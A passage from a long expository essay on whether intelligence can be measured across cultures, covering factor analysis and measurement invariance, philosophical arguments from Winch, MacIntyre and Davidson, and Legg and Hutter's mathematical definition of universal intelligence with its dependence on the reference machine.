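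They also disagreed with Mazzaferro and colleagues, who thought the study showed only that Western tasks fail outside the West. When a Himba child is about to start school, it is worth knowing how well she copes with unfamiliar school-like demands, even if this reveals little about how well she controls her attention while herding.

Niebaum is right that the scores aren't just a record of time spent in class, but that doesn't explain the gaps between the groups. A test can rank children sensibly within each group and still be useless for comparing the groups. Suppose a teacher gave an English spelling test to a class in London and a class in Paris. In both classes, scores would probably rise with age and correlate with school marks. The London class would score much higher, but that wouldn't show that Londoners are better at spelling in general.

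### One factor in 31 countries

Universalists have stronger evidence in the correlations between tests, which they interpret with factor analysis. Suppose many people take three tests, of words, numbers and shapes. Words and numbers correlate at 0.56, words and shapes at 0.48, and numbers and shapes at 0.42. A researcher looks for a single unseen quantity, called a factor, that could account for all three correlations. Each test has a loading, which is its correlation with the factor. If the loadings are 0.8 for words, 0.7 for numbers and 0.6 for shapes, the product of any two loadings equals the correlation between those two tests, so one factor is enough.

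The square of a test's loading is the share of the variation in its scores that the factor accounts for. Here the shares are 64%, 49% and 36%, or about half on average. One factor is often not enough for a larger set of tests, because some of them, such as the word tests, correlate especially strongly with one another. The researcher then extracts several factors and, if those correlate, analyses them in the same way. A single factor at this second step also counts as *g*.

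Warne and Burningham (2019), in *Spearman's g found in 31 non-Western nations*, collected existing test results for 52,340 people in 97 samples from 31 countries. Factor analysis produced a single factor in 71 samples. In 23 of the other 26, analyzing the correlations between the factors then produced a single factor. This second step was impossible for two of the remaining three samples, and the last gave more than one factor under one method of analysis but not under another. On average, the first factor accounted for 45.9% of the variation in scores, similar to Western results.

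The second-step results are weaker evidence than the 71 samples that produced one factor in the first step, because when the first step produces only two or three factors, the second has hardly any room to find more than one. The first-step results are especially good evidence because Warne and Burningham chose their methods before they saw the data. Some of the data also came from researchers who doubted that *g* was important, including Sternberg. Warne, commenting on the paper on the annotation site Hypothesis (2019), calls this particularly strong evidence, because sceptics would be the most likely to include tests that break the pattern. Yet nearly all of their samples produced *g*. One of the ambiguous exceptions came from forager-farmers in Bolivia with little schooling, the kind of people about whom there is least information.

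This result counts against the radical relativist view that abilities in other cultures have quite different structures. Warne concluded that intelligence can show itself differently from one culture to another, with *g* underlying it in everyone. That conclusion goes well beyond what opinion surveys about the word "intelligence" could establish.

But the study does not show the level of ability in different societies and cannot be used to compare them. The paper includes this warning, which Warne described on Hypothesis as absolutely essential to understanding it. Comparing societies requires a test with measurement invariance.

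### When equal scores mean different things

A test has measurement invariance across two groups if people of equal ability can expect equal scores regardless of group. Suppose that in a town where children grow up with printed diagrams, a child's score on a puzzle test is 10 plus twice the child's ability. In a village without printed diagrams, children lose six marks while working out what the page is for, so the score is 4 plus twice the ability. A town child with an ability of 10 then scores 30, while a more able village child, with an ability of 12, scores only 28.

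Within the village the test still works well, since abler children score higher. Taking six marks off everybody in a group doesn't change any correlation within that group, so the problem doesn't show up in the correlations either. A researcher who analysed the correlations in each place separately, as Warne and Burningham did, could find the same single factor in both without noticing the missing marks.

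The groups can also differ in how many marks each unit of ability adds. If a unit adds two marks in the town and one in the village, a ten-mark gap between two town children means they differ by five units, but the same gap between two village children means ten. Researchers therefore check for invariance in three stages. They ask whether the same tests belong to the same factor in both groups, then whether the loadings (the marks each unit of ability adds) are equal, and then whether people of equal ability score the same on average on each test. Researchers can compare the two groups' averages only if the tests pass all three stages.

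Wray and colleagues did this with three tests of executive function. A single factor fitted the results in each country, accounting for 50% of the differences in scores in Guatemala, 46% in the Philippines and 42% in South Africa. But the loadings differed across countries, so the tests failed at the second stage. This happened even though the researchers had replaced unfamiliar foods in a memory task, for instance using papaya instead of pumpkin in Guatemala. The single factor is also less informative than it sounds, because a one-factor model fits almost any three positive correlations perfectly and can properly fail only with four or more tests.

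Raven's matrices have a similar problem. Gonthier cites a detailed review of African studies, which found that the test was less closely related to *g* in African samples than in Western ones. The review also found little support for invariance, which means that a test measures the same thing in the same way across groups.

Some tests do better, at least among people with similar schooling. *A cross-cultural comparison between South African and British students* examined the Wechsler scale, the most widely used intelligence test for adults. The South Africans had English as a second language and came from poorer schools, but they knew English well and were used to taking tests. The test as a whole did not seem to work the same way in both groups, and all the verbal parts showed cross-cultural differences. But the matrix puzzles and the memory tasks that needed little language showed no evidence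 of bias.

A universalist could find this somewhat encouraging, because more people may come to fit the same scale, at least for some abilities, as more of the world's children go to school. A relativist would reply that these people would share a scale because they share the institution of schooling, as one would expect if the scale depends on culture. People who never went to school would still not fit it, including nearly everyone who lived before the nineteenth century.

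### A thermometer or a price index

If *g* appears almost everywhere, it matters whether it causes people's scores or, like a cost-of-living index, only summarises them. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the first possibility with thermometers. If several cheap thermometers are taken to different places, their readings will correlate because temperature causes all of the readings, and a factor calculated from them represents that temperature.

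Even if *g* were only an index, the correlations would need an explanation, and there are at least two. Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916 that any test draws on many small mental processes, and that two tests correlate when they draw on some of the same ones. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* describes a modern version, in which no single process is needed for every test question, but many questions require processes for controlling attention. If this is right, and if school trains people to use those processes on arbitrary material, as the Kunene results suggest, some of what *g* summarises could come from schooling.

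The other explanation is that abilities help one another to grow. A child with a large vocabulary can follow more difficult arguments, and a child who reasons well can guess what new words mean. van der Maas and colleagues express this in an equation for how fast an ability *x*<sub>i</sub> grows:

d*x*<sub>i</sub>/d*t* = *a*<sub>i</sub>*x*<sub>i</sub>(1 − *x*<sub>i</sub>/*K*<sub>i</sub>) + *a*<sub>i</sub>*x*<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>j≠i</sub> *M*<sub>ij</sub>*x*<sub>j</sub>/*K*<sub>i</sub>

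The first part is the ability's growth by itself, at a rate *a*<sub>i</sub> up to a limit *K*<sub>i</sub>. The second is the help it gets from each other ability *x*<sub>j</sub>, with strength *M*<sub>ij</sub>. Growth stops when each ability equals its own limit plus the help from the others.

Suppose there are only two abilities, vocabulary and reasoning, and each adds half its own level to the other. One child has a limit of 6 for both and reaches 12 in both. Another has the same limit for reasoning but a limit of 10 for vocabulary, and reaches about 14.7 in reasoning and 17.3 in vocabulary. The higher limit for vocabulary has raised both abilities. In a large group of children, the two abilities will therefore correlate even if their limits are unrelated and no general ability lies behind them.

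If all the abilities help one another equally, this model predicts the same pattern of scores as a model with one general cause that affects every test equally, so correlations between tests can't distinguish the two. *Illusory Essences* (Brick, Hood and colleagues, 2021) makes the more general point that factor analysis can help refute a common cause, but positive correlations don't prove that one exists.

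People who think *g* is a cause can point out that it doesn't depend much on the choice of tests. According to *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, when a large group takes two different, varied sets of tests, the two *g* factors correlate highly. *g* also tends to be the part of the scores most closely associated with life outcomes, brain scans and genetic variants. This shows that *g* isn't an accident of one test, but an index could have the same properties. Two price indices based on large, varied baskets of goods will usually agree too, and they can predict strikes and elections without causing any price.

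In one of Warne and Burningham's samples, the first factor accounted for 86.3% of the differences in scores, far above the average. Warne attributes this to the narrow range of tests, since there were only four and three were written tests of verbal material.

The dispute is unresolved. Van der Maas and colleagues complain that a century of research hasn't shown how *g* works in the brain or how it develops. The rival theories also have problems. Critics of Thomson's idea say that some very narrow tests are closely related to *g*, although a narrow test should draw on few processes. A critic of the growth model argues that *g* is stable from age three, when the abilities have had little time to strengthen one another. Van der Maas and a colleague dispute the premise of that argument.

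On either view, a universal pattern of correlations does not by itself provide a universal scale. If *g* is a cause, two cultures can differ in how much of it people have, but researchers can't show that they do without tests that measure it the same way in a Kunene village and a British school. If *g* is an index, like a price index, there is no hidden quantity for better tests to reveal. Statisticians in Kenya and Norway can each calculate a price index, and may find that most prices rise together in both countries. To say which country is more expensive, they need a single basket of goods, and the answer will depend on whether it holds mostly maize flour or mostly cheese.

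## Do philosophical arguments show that intelligence depends on a tradition?

Some philosophers think that no agreement on what counts as intelligence could be neutral between cultures, whatever the test data show. In this respect intelligence would differ from prices, which Kenya and Norway could compare by agreeing on a basket of goods. One argument for this view starts from the use of "intelligent" as praise. Another starts from the standards people use to tell good reasoning from bad, which its proponents say belong to particular traditions.

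### Praise and description

A thick concept describes and evaluates at once. To call an act cruel, for example, is to say that it causes suffering and also to condemn it. Cave (2020), in *The Problem with Intelligence*, treats intelligence as a thick concept, and so do Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*. A relativist can build an argument on this:

1. To call an ability intelligence is partly to say that it is worth having.
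2. Cultures differ over which abilities are worth having, and how much.
3. No further standard makes one culture right about this.
4. Therefore, what counts as intelligence depends on the culture.

A prosecutor may call a fraudster highly intelligent and ask for a longer sentence because of it, but the prosecutor is still crediting the fraudster with a valuable ability, put to bad use. Such unadmiring uses of the word are therefore a weak objection. A better one is that "strong" is usually a compliment too, and nobody concludes that strength depends on who admires it. We can describe what a strong person can lift without expressing admiration, and perhaps we can describe intelligence in the same way.

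The relativist can reasonably answer that it is harder to say what proving theorems, settling quarrels and finding one's way home have in common that whistling lacks, except that people prize them as achievements of the mind. If they share nothing else, they would no longer form a group if people stopped prizing them this way. A universalist can reply that the correlations behind *g* connect these abilities. This works up to a point, but researchers include a test because they already regard it as a test of mental ability.

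Even if calling something intelligent is partly praise, the values behind that praise need not be specific to one culture. An air quality index depends on values, since officials choose which pollutants to include and set the scale according to how much they harm people. But people everywhere want to breathe, and their lungs work in much the same way. The index's readings are also still factual, because rejecting the index doesn't change how polluted the air is.

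Two cities could still want different indices if one worried most about asthma and the other about haze spoiling the view. As with Lisbon and Oslo, each could be right by its own standard. Intelligence is probably similar, since people can accept a score under a stated concept as a fact and still disagree about whether what it measures should be called "intelligence" without qualification.

Problems arise when researchers don't state their concept of intelligence. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Science value and future intelligence*, a summary of a research project, warns that values can go unnoticed in scientific methods and gain the authority of science, though they can also serve justice and welfare. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find unstated values in definitions of AGI. For example, some researchers leave out physical tasks, which ranks the mental above the physical.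 OpenAI is more open about its values, defining AGI as systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work", which treats other work as less important. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues see such values as choices about which people can legitimately disagree, not as flaws.

Cave's main evidence that intelligence is value-laden is historical. Aristotle held that people who lacked reason were slaves by nature. For most of the next 2,000 years, Europeans more often justified power by divine right or inheritance, until colonial conquest made Aristotle's argument useful again. In 1916 the American psychologist Lewis Terman predicted that testing would reveal enormous racial differences in intelligence. During the First World War, psychologists tested 1.75 million US Army recruits, and in 1923 Carl Brigham used the results to rank "Nordic" people above everyone else. He later admitted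 that his analysis of inherited racial differences was baseless.

This history shows that people have used the concept to justify their power over others, but it doesn't establish relativism, and Cave doesn't claim that it does. Cave takes no side on the science of general intelligence and doesn't want to abandon the word. Brigham's case also causes some difficulty for relativists. They can say that his evidence didn't support his claims, but it is harder for them to say that a society which defined intelligence to flatter its rulers had defined it badly.

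Cave also reports that people in the eighteenth century thought industriousness and frugality were the most important qualities. But they may have agreed with people today about who was clever, just as the Chewa could rank respectfulness above *nzelu* without confusing the two.

### The judges in the Turing test

In Alan Turing's 1950 test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. If the judge can't guess correctly more than half the time, the computer passes. Fischbach, Vandemeulebroucke and van Wynsberghe (2023), in *Mind who's testing*, argue that this apparently open-ended test assumes a conception of intelligence from the Global North, their term for the societies that colonialism left with most of the power.

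They give three reasons. First, typed conversation can't fully show the social, emotional and moral abilities that many societies include in intelligence. Second, the machine has to deceive the judge to pass, although many cultures, especially in Asia and Africa, treat moral integrity as a sign of intelligence. Third, the result depends on who takes part. Judges will probably decide that whoever answers most like them is the human, so a person from an unfamiliar background could lose to a machine tailored to the judge. The Loebner Prize, a yearly contest based on the test, drew its judges from English-speaking countries, and most were academics.

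The point about deception is the weakest, because Fischbach and colleagues grant that the rules of a game may make deception innocent, and someone who bluffs at cards isn't a liar. The point about judges is stronger, because it implies that the same machine could pass with one panel and fail with another. But organisers could fix this by recruiting judges more widely, and Fischbach and colleagues treat it as a practical problem. The restriction to typing is built into the test and shows that the test misses part of intelligence, but a universalist can accept that.

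Fischbach and colleagues also report that psychologists widely agree that the mental processes behind intelligence are the same across cultures. But they deny that these processes count as intelligence apart from a society that values them. Their case against a single universal concept therefore rests on the thick-concept argument, which the Turing test illustrates without adding a new premise.

### Witchcraft and consistency

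The philosopher Peter Winch argued that standards of reasoning can differ between cultures in a 1964 essay about the Azande of central Africa. The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard had reported that the Azande blamed misfortunes on witchcraft and believed it passed from father to son. One proven witch should therefore make every man in his clan a witch, but the Azande didn't draw that conclusion. Evans-Pritchard thought they had left an obvious contradiction unresolved.

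Lukes (2000), in *Different cultures, different rationalities?*, recounts Winch's answer that the Azande weren't trying to build a scientific theory, so a European who pushes their beliefs to a contradiction has misunderstood them. Their rites may have been a way of living with misfortune and the resentment it causes, rather than a poor method of growing crops. Winch concluded that societies don't always share standards of rationality.

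Winch was arguing partly against the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who had written that societies take certain criteria to be rational partly because they are rational. MacIntyre later moved closer to Winch. Lutz (2019), in *Narrative and the Rationality of Traditions*, quotes his claim from 1988 that there are "rationalities rather than rationality". On this view, people learn to reason within a community whose earlier members worked out its standards, and nobody can step outside all such traditions to judge between them. A relativist about intelligence could use these ideas as follows:

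1. We can judge reasoning as good or bad only by some standard.
2. Every such standard belongs to a tradition.
3. Therefore, reasoning is good or bad only relative to a tradition.
4. Intelligence is the ability to reason well.
5. Therefore, intelligence is relative to a tradition.

Winch and MacIntyre were writing about rationality. Their arguments apply to intelligence only if intelligence is the ability to reason well by a tradition's standards, which is doubtful. Rationality concerns whether people have good reasons for what they believe and do, while intelligence is an ability. A brilliant lawyer can spend years defending an absurd conspiracy theory, and a person of modest intelligence can believe only what the evidence supports. A Zande elder who argued skilfully about witchcraft might have been just as intelligent as Evans-Pritchard, and both men might have used the same ability even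 if they accepted different standards.

The extra step is more plausible for test scores, because someone has to decide which answers are correct. A question might show a hoe, a spade and a yam and ask which two belong together. A person could pair the hoe with the spade because both are tools, or with the yam because a hoe digs up yams. A marking key that accepts only the first answer applies one standard of good classification. If that standard belongs to a tradition, the score depends on that tradition, although the ability to classify things might not.

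Winch thought there were limits to how far standards can differ. He held that beliefs must be checkable against some independent reality, and that we can understand another society's reasoning only if it meets some standard of consistency. But he also held that only the society's wider way of life shows what counts as consistent there, so it is hard to tell how much this standard rules out.

### When a tradition fails by its own standards

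MacIntyre denied that he was a relativist, and Grant's *Thomist or Relativist?* explains his argument. Every tradition has problems that its members recognise by their own standards. The members usually solve these problems, but sometimes they fail repeatedly, which MacIntyre calls an epistemological crisis. They may then learn a rival tradition from the inside and find that it does better. Switching to the rival is rational only if it explains why their own tradition ran into trouble, overcomes the problem, and is not in a crisis of its own. They need no neutral standard, because they can see the failure by the old standards and explain it by the new ones.

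MacIntyre holds that only justification varies with tradition, and that anyone who claims something is true claims it is true for all times and places.

Intelligence testing may offer an example. Many comparisons between cultures have failed psychologists' own checks for measurement invariance, and studies of abilities in local settings, such as Serpell's with wire and pencils, help explain why. Someone can accept that explanation and still believe in mental testing. The rival approach may also be in crisis, because it hasn't produced a way of comparing people across cultures either.

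Seipel (2015), in *In defense of the rationality of traditions*, describes a dilemma that critics have posed for MacIntyre. If his theory is independent of every tradition, it seems to be the kind of theory he said nobody could have. If it depends on the standards of his own tradition, people in other traditions seem to have no reason to accept it, which leads back to relativism. Seipel thinks the objection is mistaken. One reply is that a claim can come from a single tradition and still be true of the others. For example, Portuguese sailors using their own methods could draw an accurate map of the coast of Japan, and Japanese sailors could find out that it was accurate by using it.

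A bigger limitation is that MacIntyre's account can justify preferring one tradition over another only when one of them has failed by its own standards. A village that values considerate children and a school system that values quick ones may both do well by their own standards for generations. The account would then give no way to decide which has the better idea of intelligence.

### Recognising a different way of thinking

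The philosopher Davidson (1974) argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* that the idea of wholly different ways of thinking makes no sense. He reasoned that points of view can differ only if they can be plotted on a common system of coordinates, which means they are comparable. He cited the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, who claimed that the metaphysics in the Hopi language was too alien to match up with English, even though he used English to explain what Hopi sentences meant.

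Davidson argues that we can credit strangers with complicated beliefs and intentions only if we can interpret what they say. If we could interpret none of it, we would have no grounds for thinking that they were speaking at all. The same problem arose in choosing Luo words to translate, because nobody could recognise a standard of intelligence that had nothing in common with their own.

Small differences between languages might add up to one we can't translate. We might be able to translate Saturnian, for example, and the Saturnians might be able to translate Plutonian, even though we can't. Davidson replied that we would have only the Saturnians' word for this, and that if they seemed to say they were translating Plutonian, we would have to wonder whether we had translated them correctly.

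Wang (2009) explains in *On Davidson's Refutation of Conceptual Schemes and Conceptual Relativism* that Davidson also rejected the milder idea that conceptual schemes differ in part. An interpreter has to work out what strangers mean and what they believe at the same time. Davidson's solution, the principle of charity, is to assume that most of their beliefs are true by the interpreter's own standards. When they then say something odd, the interpreter can always attribute it to an unusual belief instead of a different concept.

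The Baganda villagers who associated *obugezi* with slowness may have had a different concept of intelligence, or they may have shared the English one and believed that people who take their time get better answers. That belief would be true or false for everyone, so it would not support relativism. A researcher could help distinguish these explanations by asking villagers whether a quick child or a slow child has more *obugezi* when both give equally good answers. Villagers who chose the slow child would apparently value slowness itself, and it would then be implausible that they differed from English speakers only in their beliefs.

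Wang replies that Davidson refuted only the notion of a conceptual scheme as a language made up of sentences its speakers hold true. A scheme could instead be a set of basic concepts. Wang also considers the principle of charity untenable. Modest relativists accept that schemes share a good deal, so Davidson's argument works best against the claim that schemes differ completely. Relativists about intelligence need only claim that schemes give different weights to abilities that everyone recognises.

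A dispute between the anthropologists Marshall Sahlins and Gananath Obeyesekere about Captain James Cook gives another reason to doubt charity. In late 1778 Cook's ships reached Hawaii during a festival for the god Lono. Sahlins holds that the Hawaiians took Cook for a form of Lono. Obeyesekere thinks they had too much practical sense to believe this of a Briton who spoke no Hawaiian. Sahlins answers that Hawaiian gods came from beyond the horizon, so the Hawaiians would have expected a god to be foreign.

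Lukes prefers Sahlins's way of interpreting the Hawaiians, because Obeyesekere, like Davidson, tends to replace strange beliefs with familiar ones. Lukes had once recommended charity to anthropologists, and the dispute changed his mind. But he rejects Sahlins's conclusion that different cultures have different rationalities. On Sahlins's own account, the Hawaiians noticed that Cook arrived in the right season and sailed round the island as the god's image travelled. They reasoned from evidence, using premises that Cook's crew didn't share.

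### Whether relativism refutes itself

Winch worried about the paradoxes of the ancient Greek philosopher Protagoras, who said that man is the measure of all things. One paradox concerns the claim that every truth holds only for the people who accept it. If the claim itself holds only for the people who accept it, everyone else can ignore it. If it holds for everybody, at least one truth isn't relative, so the claim is false.

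Relativists about intelligence can avoid refuting themselves by claiming only that what counts as intelligence depends on a tradition, not that all truth does. This narrower claim could be true for everyone. Similarly, how hot a good curry should be depends on who is eating it, but the fact that it depends on the eater is not itself a matter of taste.

However, this escape weakens one of the relativist's own arguments. If people conclude that intelligence is relative because all standards of reasoning are relative, then the standards behind their own argument are relative too, and it should persuade only those whose tradition already accepts that kind of argument. They could follow MacIntyre and say that the conclusion is true for everyone, though only some traditions can justify it, but then they have given up relativism about truth. The thick-concept argument avoids this problem because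 it needs only values to be relative, not logic.

### Problems that everybody has

Lukes thinks that all cultures share the task of getting the world right, which means understanding, predicting and controlling their surroundings. Extended from rationality to intelligence, the argument runs:

1. People everywhere have to learn about their surroundings and plan for what will happen.
2. Whether they succeed doesn't depend only on what their culture believes.
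3. The abilities that help them succeed are at least part of intelligence.
4. Therefore, part of intelligence has a standard that is independent of culture.

This is the most convincing universalist reply. A herder who misjudges the rains loses animals, whatever the neighbours think of the decision. Even the claim that these abilities belong to intelligence has some support, because every group in the main studies of what people mean by "intelligence" included knowledge or problem solving.

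A follower of Winch could object that a rain rite isn't a failed weather forecast, because it also helps people face a drought together. Lukes accepts that many societies don't separate practical aims from religious and social ones, but he answers that the practical aim is still there, so anything that serves it better will matter to the people involved. Evans-Pritchard could therefore fairly ask why the Azande didn't notice that their magic failed, and he found 22 answers.

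The relativist's best answer is that people share these problems only when we describe them vaguely. Everyone has to get food, but a seal hunter in Greenland and a rice farmer in Java need different skills, and "getting food" provides no scale for ranking one against the other. A universalist may reply that both had to learn their skills, so we could compare how fast they learn. The result would depend on what they had to learn, because the farmer's child might be quicker with seedlings and the hunter's child quicker with tracks in the snow. The argument from shared problems therefore supports a common list of abilities but doesn't settle how much each should count.

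### The positions that remain

Philosophical arguments don't refute full relativism, the view that no further standard can correct a tradition's idea of intelligence, if its supporters state it carefully. A full relativist can accept that traditions overlap, that scores under a stated standard are facts, and that relativism itself is true for everybody. But a full relativist can criticise a community only for misapplying its standard of intelligence or on other grounds, such as injustice, and not for having the wrong standard. If Terman's circle had defined intelligence as whatever educated white men did best, and applied that definition accurately, a full relativist could call the definition unjust but couldn't say that it got intelligence wrong.

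Another possibility is that intelligence has a common core with local additions. In 1967 Lukes made a similar proposal about rationality, separating the criteria of truth and logic that any society with a language must have from those that depend on context. The core of intelligence might be learning, drawing inferences and planning. The Luo could add consideration for others, and some Americans could add speed. The philosophical arguments favour this position, because shared problems make a core likely and differing values explain the additions. People who accept the same core can still weigh its parts differently, and a universalist can say that the local additions are separate virtues rather than parts of intelligence.

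The last position is universalism with local tests. It resembles the model Sternberg preferred, in which intelligence has the same dimensions everywhere. None of the relativist arguments rules this out, but the tests have to be linked before anyone can compare their scores. We can convert Celsius to Fahrenheit because we can put both thermometers in the same melting ice and boiling water. Nobody has found similar shared reference points for linking a test that uses wire in Zambia to one that uses pencils in England.

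## Can mathematics supply a measure of intelligence free of cultural choices?

A mathematical definition of intelligence would not depend on wire, pencils or printed puzzles, and could in principle apply to people, crows and computers. The best-known attempt is *Universal Intelligence*, by the AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007). They collected definitions by psychologists and other experts and reduced them to one idea, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Then they expressed each part of that idea mathematically.

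### From goals to a score

An agent is anything that chooses actions, whether a program or a person pressing keys, and an environment is whatever responds to those actions. At each turn, the environment sends an observation and a reward, a number from 0 to 1, and the agent then chooses an action. Nobody has to explain the goal in words, because the agent can learn what to do from the rewards, as a dog learns from treats.

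Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game in which the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and gets a reward when it is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one, which is right half the time, while a guess of zero or a guess of two is right only a quarter of the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

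An agent's value in an environment, V, is the total reward it can expect there. To add up rewards, we have to decide how much later ones count. Suppose one agent soon finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round, while another explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the explorer trails by 36 to 90, but after 1,000 it leads by 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter allow only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1. Each environment then has its own balance between early and late rewards, so they don't have to set one time scale for all of them. The coin game might give a reward of 1/2 for a correct guess in the first round, 1/4 in the second and so on. Always guessing one head would then have a value of 0.5.

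Legg and Hutter's "wide range" includes every environment that a computer program could simulate. There are infinitely many, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler ones, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. The expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, but the formula 2*k*<sup>4</sup> − 20*k*<sup>3</sup> + 70*k*<sup>2</sup> − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when *k* runs from 1 to 4, and then it gives 58. A person who answered 58 would get no marks, despite having found a rule that fits.

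The complexity of an environment, K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen computer, the reference machine. A trillion zeros in a row are simple, because a short program can print them, but a long record of coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight. The agent's score, which Legg and Hutter call its universal intelligence, is the weighted total of its values:

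Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V(μ, π)

Here π is the policy, the rule by which the agent chooses actions. Each μ is a single environment, whereas Majumdar used μ for a distribution of tasks.

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would get a very low score, because chess is only one environment and not a very simple one. A basic program that keeps a table of which actions have paid off would beat it, since it can pick up simple patterns in almost any environment. An imaginary agent called AIXI, which always takes the action with the best expected reward under these weights, would get the highest possible score. No program can work out K for every environment, so no real computer can run AIXI, and researchers can only estimate any agent's score.

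Legg and Hutter weren't sure how well people would score on their measure. Much of the human brain is specialised for human senses, and they wondered whether some machine learning algorithms might compare quite well with it. If so, machines may have been close to surpassing people by this standard in 2007. People who predict that machines will surpass us in 2030 are unlikely to have this standard in mind.

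### The village as an environment

The psychologist Anne Anastasi defined intelligence as the abilities a person needs to survive and advance within a particular culture. Legg and Hutter reply that culture is part of the agent's environment. A Luo village where people reward consideration for others and a London exam hall are then two environments, and an agent gets credit for doing well in either. They say that people who design ordinary intelligence tests choose and weight the problems partly according to their own culture and values. Legg and Hutter say their measure avoids this and is "in no way anthropocentric". In their view, computation isn't the product of any culture, since all the general models of computation people have proposed turned out to be equally powerful.

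This answers part of the relativist's case by explaining, much as Sternberg's view does, how obedience can be intelligent behaviour in one place and not in another under a single standard. But the weight given to each setting, whether village or exam hall, depends on the length of the program that describes it, not on the villagers' judgment.

The mathematics also can't show that intelligence consists of achieving goals. Legg and Hutter accept that their score measures intelligence only if the verbal definition behind it is reasonable. In an environment that rewards profit, the boy who sells charcoal and keeps the money scores as well as the boy who takes it home. Someone who thinks the second boy is more intelligent disagrees with the definition itself, which the calculation assumes.

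### Two machines, two rankings

Reference machines differ in which instructions they have built in, as programming languages do, so an environment that takes a short program on one machine may take a long one on another. Suppose there are only three environments. Agent A does well in the first and badly in the others, and agent B does the opposite:

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Score |
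|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's value | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | – |
| B's value | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | – |
| Weights if the complexities are 1, 2 and 3 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | A 0.525, B 0.45 |
| Weights if the complexities are 3, 2 and 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | A 0.2625, B 0.6375 |

A is more intelligent under one reference machine and B under the other, though neither agent's behavior changes. This toy example uses three environments instead of infinitely many, and its programs are unrealistically short. But Legg and Hutter themselves acknowledge that changing the reference machine can change which of two agents counts as more intelligent.

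A theorem does limit how much an environment's complexity can differ between two machines. If each machine can imitate the other by running a translator program, the difference can't exceed the length of the longer translator. A small fixed difference hardly matters when measuring the complexity of a huge file, but it matters much more for the weights, because each bit doubles or halves them. Two bits were enough to reverse the ranking of A and B, and a difference of 20 bits changes a weight about a millionfold.

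### How doing nothing can come top

Leike and Hutter (2015) later proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that any policy a computer can follow will score as close as one likes to the maximum with some choice of reference machine, so even an agent that does nothing can be rated as almost the most intelligent.

The proof starts by picking a policy to favour, such as doing nothing. It then describes an environment that behaves just like the usual weighted mixture of environments as long as the agent does nothing. If the agent ever does anything else, its reward drops to zero for good, a state Leike and Hutter call hell.

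The next step is to choose a machine on which this special environment has a very short program, so that it gets, say, 99% of the weight. An agent that acts will then earn no further reward in 99% of cases and at most 1 in the rest, so it can expect no more than 0.01. Doing nothing is better if its expected reward exceeds about 0.01, which is possible because some ordinary environments reward idleness. If its expected reward is lower, a machine that gives the special environment even more weight will work. An idle agent gets no evidence against the threat, because the special environment looks exactly like the usual mixture until the agent acts. The best policy under these weights is therefore to do nothing, at least for as long as further steps would noticeably affect the score.

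Leike and Hutter call this weighting a dogmatic prior because fear of hell makes the agent conform to an arbitrary ideology. The idle agent ranks first because the new weights lower the other agents' scores, not because they raise its own.

A different machine can bring AIXI's score close to zero. This time the special environment depends only on the agent's first action. The action AIXI would take first leads to a reward of 0 forever, and any other action leads to a reward of 1 forever. If this environment has 99% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99. AIXI is the most intelligent agent only on the machine that supplied its weights, and Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

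Across all computable environments, no agent dominates any other, because whatever one agent does differently from another, some environment rewards that difference. Dominance therefore can't be used to rank agents without weighting the environments.

### Natural machines and simple agents

The machines in these proofs are obviously rigged, and a defender of the measure can reply that only natural ones should count. Legg and Hutter had already suggested allowing only very simple reference machines. They expected the choice among simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents, and reported that the ranking of some simple agents wasn't very sensitive to it either. From lowest to highest, that ranking is an agent that acts at random, one that keeps a table of rewards, one that remembers more of the past, and one that also plans a step ahead.

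The stable order is reassuring, but this was an easy case because each of the last two agents can use nearly every pattern that the one before it can, and more. People and AI systems aren't related in this way. Each may do well where the other does badly, like A and B in the table, and the weights matter most in such cases.

Nobody has found a principled way to pick the natural machine. Leike and Hutter describe an attempt that Markus Müller published in 2010. He imagined machines imitating one another at random, with shorter translators more likely. Machines that turned up more often than others in the long run could have counted as the natural ones, but the process never settles into stable frequencies.

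Another idea is to accept only machines that can translate to and from some standard machine with short programs. But someone must still choose the standard machine, and the rule might not exclude the rigged ones. With a threshold of 0.01, by Leike and Hutter's figures, the rigged machine needs a translator of at most 7 bits to run the standard one. The translator that lets the standard machine run the rigged one can also be short if the favoured policy is as simple as doing nothing.

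Leike and Hutter discuss one standard that an agent can meet whichever machine is chosen. In every environment, the agent's average shortfall from the best it could still achieve must shrink to zero over time. But an agent can meet this standard by walking into a trap, because nothing better is achievable from inside it. The standard also concerns only the infinitely long run, so it can't be used to predict whether machines will be ahead of people in 2030.

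### Should simple environments count for more?

In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) question the weighting by simplicity itself. They say that "simplicity" is a vague word that people interpret very differently, and that they know of no serious reason to believe simpler environments are more likely to be real. They point out that simple and complex things exist together throughout nature, since particles make up galaxies and individual people make up nations.

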